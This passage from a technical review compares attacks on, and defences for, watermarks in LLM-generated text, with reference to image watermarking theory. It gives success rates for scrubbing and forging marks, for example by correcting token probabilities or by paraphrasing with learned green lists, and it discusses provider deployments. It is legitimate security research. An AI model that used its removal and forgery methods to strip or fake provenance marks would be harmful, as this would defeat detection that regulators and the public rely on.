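But the paper uses "removal" to mean cancelling the watermark's bias as the text is generated, rather than editing a finished text. At each step, the attacker sees the watermarked model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, estimates which tokens are green, and corrects the probabilities before choosing one. This is the nearest equivalent in text to subtracting an estimated carrier from an image. The paper proves that the corrected probabilities approach the unmarked ones as the errors in the estimated green lists and the estimated bias shrink.

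Its experiments fit that proof. The ranges below cover three sets of prompts, and the detector had a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Model | Tokens given the right colour | Detected before correction | Detected after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85–87% | 89–99% | 2–10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 82–98% | 6–18% |
| Mistral 7B | 74–75% | 87–99% | 13–26% |

Attackers who knew the lists better generally removed more of the watermark. This pattern comes from only three models, but it is what we would expect from the image theory. Learning a watermark does predict removing it when the scrubber can act directly on the probabilities.

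MarkSec's version had to scrub existing text. A forger can choose wording that suits the learned preferences, but a scrubber has to preserve the meaning of someone else's text. Each replacement also changes the context of later words, so what the scrubber has learned about the original text may no longer apply.

That asymmetry might explain a low score but not one of exactly zero, since even clumsy edits should disrupt some of the three-token contexts the watermark uses. Li and colleagues do not explain the result, but they report configuring De-Mark for a window of one token. A scrubber that used only one preceding token would have the wrong lists for a watermark that uses three. If the method also drew its replacement words from the watermarked model, as the original does, the new text would be watermarked again. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the forgeries succeeded if they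 used the same setting. The zero is therefore poor evidence that learned lists are useless for scrubbing.

### When stolen information makes the difference

Jovanović and colleagues claim that stealing the watermark greatly strengthens scrubbing, and their experiment tests this more directly than MarkSec does. They ran the same paraphraser, DIPPER, with and without learned scores. Adding the scores raised its success against SelfHash from at most 3% to at least 76%.

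Learned scores also make the paraphraser change more, which could account for some of the gain, but results from other methods suggest that it doesn't account for most of it. Five rounds of DIPPER without the scores succeeded only 12% to 32% of the time, and the successful rewrites were less similar in meaning to the originals than those made with the scores. Rewording by ChatGPT succeeded 16% to 20% of the time, although its successful rewrites were at least as close in meaning to the originals as the score-based ones. Learning the watermark therefore made removal much more reliable, as the image theory suggests, but didn't always preserve more of the meaning.

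The main difference from MarkSec is probably text length. Jovanović and colleagues chose texts that averaged more than 1,000 tokens, or about 900 after paraphrasing, because earlier work had found that DIPPER alone could scrub most watermarks from texts under 400 tokens. MarkSec capped several methods' rewrites at 200 or 256 tokens.

A detector can still flag a long text after rewriting has removed most of the evidence. The 200-token KGW passage in the earlier example had a z-score of 10.7. If rewriting left a fifth of its extra green tokens, the score would fall to about 2.1, below the 3.1 needed for a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. A 900-token passage would still score about 4.6 after the same rewrite and be detected, so a scrubber needs some way to target the green tokens that remain.

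So the two findings hold under different conditions. General rewriting usually removes the watermark when a text is only a few hundred tokens long or when many preceding tokens influence the green list, and stolen information then adds little. Stolen information helps most with long texts whose watermark depends on few preceding tokens. No study has yet compared scrubbing with and without stolen information on the same texts at several lengths, which would be the clearest test of this explanation.

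Jovanović and colleagues go further and dispute that resistance to spoofing and scrubbing are at odds. They accept the trade-off for a scrubber with no extra knowledge. But they argue that a watermark that survives blind rewriting because it depends on little context loses that protection once someone has learned which tokens it favors. The 15% loss that Carmona and colleagues report for Unigram measures its resistance to people who haven't learned its list. With learned scores, Jovanović and colleagues scrubbed Unigram from most long texts.

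The gain from learning also varied between designs. Averaged over two models and two sets of prompts, the scores raised DIPPER's success rate by about 80 percentage points for SelfHash, 75 for Unigram, 49 for KGW with a one-token window, and 15 for KGW2-Sum. DIPPER alone already scrubbed most KGW2-Sum texts, so the learned scores could add little.

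## Designs that limit what outputs reveal

A fainter watermark leaks its key more slowly but is also harder for its owner to detect, so designers in both fields have looked for other protections. Image researchers shaped their marks so that many keys would fit the marked images equally well. Text researchers have mostly tried to limit how often observers see each green list in use.

### Security classes for images

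François Cayre and Patrick Bas proposed a scale for image watermarks in *Kerckhoffs-Based Embedding Security Classes for WOA Data Hiding* (2008). WOA stands for watermarked-only attack, so their observer does not know the messages. They defined four classes, from weakest to strongest:

- Insecure: the marked images fit only one key.
- Key-secure: the marked images fit a whole family of keys equally well, but rule out the others.
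- Subspace-secure: the marked images have the same statistics whatever the key, so they reveal nothing about it.
- Stego-secure: the marked images also have the same statistics as unmarked ones, so the observer cannot even tell that there is a watermark.

Plain spread spectrum is insecure because its symbols are always +1 or −1. With two carriers, the marks fall on the four corners of a square, and source separation recovers the carriers from those corners.

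Natural watermarking, one of the two designs that Mathon, Cayre and Bas tested on photographs, leaves no corners to find. The embedder computes the unmarked host's total for each carrier. It leaves the total alone if the sign already matches the message bit, and otherwise reverses the sign and keeps the size. In the earlier four-sample example, the host (6, −3, −4, 2) gave totals of 5 and 3. To hide the message 01, the embedder keeps the 5 and changes the 3 to −3, which gives the marked list (4.5, −1.5, −5.5, 3.5).

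If the host's totals follow a bell curve centred on zero and the message bits are random, the marked totals follow the same curve, so the watermark is stego-secure. But the embedder can't choose how strong the mark is. Where the host's total is close to zero, the marked total is too, and a little noise reverses the bit. If the noise in a total is typically s times as large as the host's total, the detector misreads a share arctan(s)/π of the bits. The table compares this watermark with plain spread spectrum that changes the image by the same amount on average.

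| Noise power relative to the host | Bits misread, natural watermarking | Bits misread, plain spread spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% |
| One tenth | 10% | 9% |
| Equal | 25% | 16% |

Natural watermarking makes fewer errors than plain spread spectrum when there is no noise, because the host never masks the mark, but it loses this advantage as the noise grows. The embedder can strengthen the mark by also multiplying every total by a constant. Tripling the totals cuts the error rate at equal noise from 25% to 10%, but it also multiplies the power of the change to the image by five. Plain spread spectrum with that much distortion would misread only about 1%. The stronger version is also only key-secure. Its marked images vary more in the space that contains the carriers than elsewhere, so an observer can find that space, which is enough to remove the mark.

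Circular watermarking, the other design, divides a fixed amount of power among the carriers at random for each image. With two carriers, the marks spread evenly around a circle, so no direction stands out. This makes the watermark key-secure. It also makes individual bits less reliable, since a bit that gets little of the power in an image is easy to lose.

Both designs fail once the observer knows the messages. For example, if a bit is 0 in every image, its total is always positive, so the carrier shows up in the average. Outputs from a text watermark with no message resemble images that all carry the same known bit, so this way of hiding the secret is of little use for text.

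### Longer context windows

The simplest protection for a text watermark is a longer context window, which works well against observers who only read what the model writes. The protection doesn't depend on one kind of text or one strength of bias, since it also held in further tests by Carmona and colleagues that used text prompted from books and a weaker bias. In those tests, the detector accepted at most 6% of the counting forger's texts for SynthID, DiPmark and KGW-4, compared with 44% to 100% for the watermarks whose preferences recur often.

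Long windows make a text watermark less resistant to rewording. The watermark can be strong and still go undetected when the detector looks up the wrong lists. Natural watermarking is also fragile, but because some of its marks are very faint. Designers of text watermarks therefore have more room for improvement, since a better detector might recover a signal that is still in the text.

A longer window also gives little protection against someone who can query the model about chosen contexts, as De-Mark's results showed, or against someone who changes a few words of a genuine text.

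### Several keys

A provider can instead watermark each answer with a key picked at random from several. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, first posted in July 2025, combines this with a detector that accepts a text as genuine only if it finds a watermark under exactly one key. In the paper's experiments, this cut forgers' success rate from nearly 100% to 2%.

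The rule works because a forger who can't tell which key marked which text learns a blend of all the keys. The forged text then favours tokens from several green lists, so the detector finds a watermark with more than one key. Suppose there are four keys and each has probability p of detecting a forgery, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one does is 4p(1 − p)³, which peaks at about 42% when p = 0.25 and falls to 0.4% at p = 0.9. Collecting more text raises p, so past that peak it makes the forger less successful.

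This breaks the link between observations and forgery that the image theory assumes, but only while the forger can't sort the texts by key. The paper's guarantee depends on that condition, because a forger who could sort them could again learn one key at a time.

The rule probably also causes problems for honest users. Someone who joins two genuine answers into one document may combine two keys' watermarks, and the detector would then reject the document. Testing more keys also raises the chance of a false alarm, so each key needs a stricter threshold.

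More seriously, using different keys can expose what the model would have written without a watermark. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report on its textGrain watermark, gave an example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article from a Chinese science newspaper. In the example, a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the probability is 50%, the same as without a watermark.

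Li used the example to explain why such a watermark is unbiased on average. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang and colleagues found that this property also helps scrubbers, because combining outputs made under different keys can reveal the unmarked preference. Using more keys therefore makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to remove. Carmona and colleagues point out that the problem also affects a provider with one key if editing the text changes which list applies, since each new list works like a new key.

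Providers may want several keys for reasons unrelated to security. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral in December 2026, describes a watermark that holds several hidden sets of keys and uses one set per request, so that the model doesn't give similar answers when people repeat a prompt. Mistral tested versions with 1, 4, 16 and 64 sets, and reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked 256-token texts at a 0.1% false-positive target. Using several sets should also leave a forger with less evidence about each one, but Mistral doesn't present this as a defence against forgery, and the detection rates don't measure how well it would work as one.

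### Loosening the link between window and robustness

Two recent designs try to keep the green lists hard to learn without letting a single edit change them.

#### Equivalent texture keys

Shen and colleagues proposed equivalent texture keys in 2025, which let several tokens in the window independently determine the same list, so that the list survives if an editor replaces one of them. To do this, they allow only a small number of possible hash values. Suppose the tokens in a window have the values 3, 9, 3 and 12, and the smallest value determines the list. Two tokens have the value 3, so either can be replaced without changing the list, as long as the new token's value isn't below 3.

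With few hash values, however, there are few green lists, and each recurs often enough for an observer to learn it. Shen and colleagues therefore divide the vocabulary into sections and choose the green tokens in each section separately. The choices can be combined in many ways, so there are far more possible green lists than hash values.

The SEEK paper reports that its scheme improves resistance to spoofing by 82% to 92% over earlier designs, depending on the dataset, and resistance to scrubbing by 6% to 25%. The much smaller gain against scrubbing suggests that the scheme's redundancy only partly offsets the added vulnerability to scrubbing from a longer window.

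#### KeyedLex

KeyedLex, which Carmona and colleagues introduced in November 2026, changes its green list once per sentence instead of once per token. The list depends on the grammar of the previous sentence. Software labels each word in that sentence as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, then assigns the sentence to one of four groups according to its mix of word types. For instance, "The girl ran to the shop" and "A boy swam in the lake" have the same mix, so the model uses the same list for the sentence after either one. Each group has its own secret list of half the vocabulary, and the rest of the design is public.

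The detector doesn't rely on finding the right group. It tests every sentence against all four lists and uses the previous sentence's grammar only as a hint. For a sentence of n tokens with g of them on a given list, it calculates

λ = g·log(p₁/γ) + (n − g)·log((1 − p₁)/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list and p₁ is the share of green tokens it expects if the model used that list. Suppose γ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.8 and the sentence has 20 tokens. A list that contains 16 of them scores 3.9, and one that contains 10 scores −4.5, so the right list stands out even if the hint is wrong. KGW-1 could not use this method, because its list changes with every token and one token is too little evidence to identify a list.

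The detector then combines the scores within each sentence, drops the lowest-scoring 40% of sentences, which an editor is more likely to have altered, and adds up the rest. It sets its threshold using unmarked text scored the same way, so dropping sentences doesn't raise the false-positive rate.

The table shows how KeyedLex did in the tests that Carmona and colleagues ran on the other watermarks, again with a 5% false-positive rate for forgery.

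| | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted, best forger | 33% | 56% |
| Signal lost to the most damaging edit | 53% | 60% |
| Signal SynthID lost to its most damaging edit | 66% | 68% |

Carmona and colleagues judge each watermark by whichever attack works better against it, and KeyedLex ranks above the other eight on both models. But this ranking is partly a matter of convention, because it compares a share of forgeries with a share of lost signal, which are different quantities. In the clearest comparison, KeyedLex keeps more of its signal after editing than SynthID, by 13 points on one model and 8 on the other, but forgers succeed against it several times as often. The KeyedLex detector also found only 88% of unedited watermarked texts on OPT-1.3B at a 1% false-positive rate, while SynthID's found all of them.

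Much of the robustness comes from testing every list. When Carmona and colleagues chose the list based on the previous sentence's words instead of its grammar, the signal that survived the DIPPER paraphraser fell from 62% to 39%. When they also made the detector ignore this hint and test every list, it rose to 58%. Using grammar helps more against averaging over keys, because rewording a sentence usually changes its words but not its grammar. After that attack, the detector still found 59% of the texts when the list was based on grammar, compared with 27% when it was based on words.

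The image theory doesn't explain KeyedLex's resistance to forgery. With only four lists, each recurs often, so an observer should learn them nearly as easily as Unigram's single list. Using 16 lists gives the observer about a quarter as much evidence on each as using four, yet the forgery rate stayed near 25% with 4, 8 or 16 lists. Giving the counting forger 1,000 texts instead of 200 didn't help either.

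The detector seems to provide much of the protection. Even forgers who had the true lists passed only 56% of the time on OPT-1.3B. When Carmona and colleagues made the detector read blocks of 20 tokens instead of sentences, the forgery rate rose from 30% to 54%, although the generated text revealed as much as before. This increase supports Bas and Furon's objection that a security measure based only on embedding leaves out detection. KeyedLex's low forgery rate is therefore weak evidence that its lists are hard to learn, and a forger who made better use of them might pass more often.

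### What providers have disclosed

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act is the main reason that providers now mark text. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only where technically feasible, as the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal notes. The duty does not cover systems that help with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

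The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though models launched before then had until 2 December to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The law does not specifically require watermarking or mention spoofing. In his study for the European Commission, however, Puccetti counts the difficulty of learning and forging a mark as part of its reliability, so he treats security against forgery as relevant to the duty.

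Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. Anthropic announced its own version in August 2026. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of new Claude models from the day they launch in the EU. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit marking to one region.

Anthropic explains that its key and "a few words that come before" determine which word the model picks, but it does not say how many words. It refers to a single key and says that other companies' models would have different ones, but does not say whether it ever changes its own. Its 14 August article discusses editing but not forgery.

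OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. It is adding the watermark by default to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. API customers in any country can turn it on, but it is off by default for them, including in the EU. Only approved researchers and organisations can use the detector. OpenAI says it restricts access because the detector can miss watermarks and produce false positives. Rijo reports that the detector shows whether it found an OpenAI watermark but does not identify the user. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source, so textGrain's security will have to depend on keeping its key secret.

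Like SynthID, textGrain combines the key with the context to influence each word choice. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a mixture of two older approaches, one that randomly divides the vocabulary, as green lists do, and one that draws words in a way that is unbiased on average. Its main new feature is what OpenAI calls an entropy budget, which limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use. *TextSeal2* (2026) explains that textGrain removes a set fraction of each token's entropy.

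OpenAI introduced the budget to keep the model's answers varied, but it also limits how much they reveal about the key. In Li's weather example, an even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. When the key changes the odds to 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, a reduction of 0.12 bits. This reduction equals the mutual information between the key and the word, the quantity in the equivocation formula, so an observer can learn at most 0.12 bits about the key from that choice on average. If the key fully determined the word, the choice would reveal 1 bit.

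The provider's detector can also get only 0.12 bits of evidence from that choice on average. A smaller budget therefore protects the key but makes the watermark harder to detect, much as a fainter mark does in an image. The budget also doesn't account for how often a context recurs, which largely determines whether an observer can combine these small amounts of evidence.

OpenAI has published more figures on editing than Anthropic has. 樊 reports that, with a 1% false-positive target, the detector found the mark in 92% of 400-token texts, but in only 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words and 17% after they replaced 25%. These rates fit the pattern for watermarks that base each token preference on several preceding tokens.

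No comparable figures exist for forgery of the deployed versions. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID as Google released it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public. The low forgery rates they found for SynthID are therefore only indirect evidence about Claude's watermark, which may use a different window or settings, and even weaker evidence about textGrain, which is a different design.
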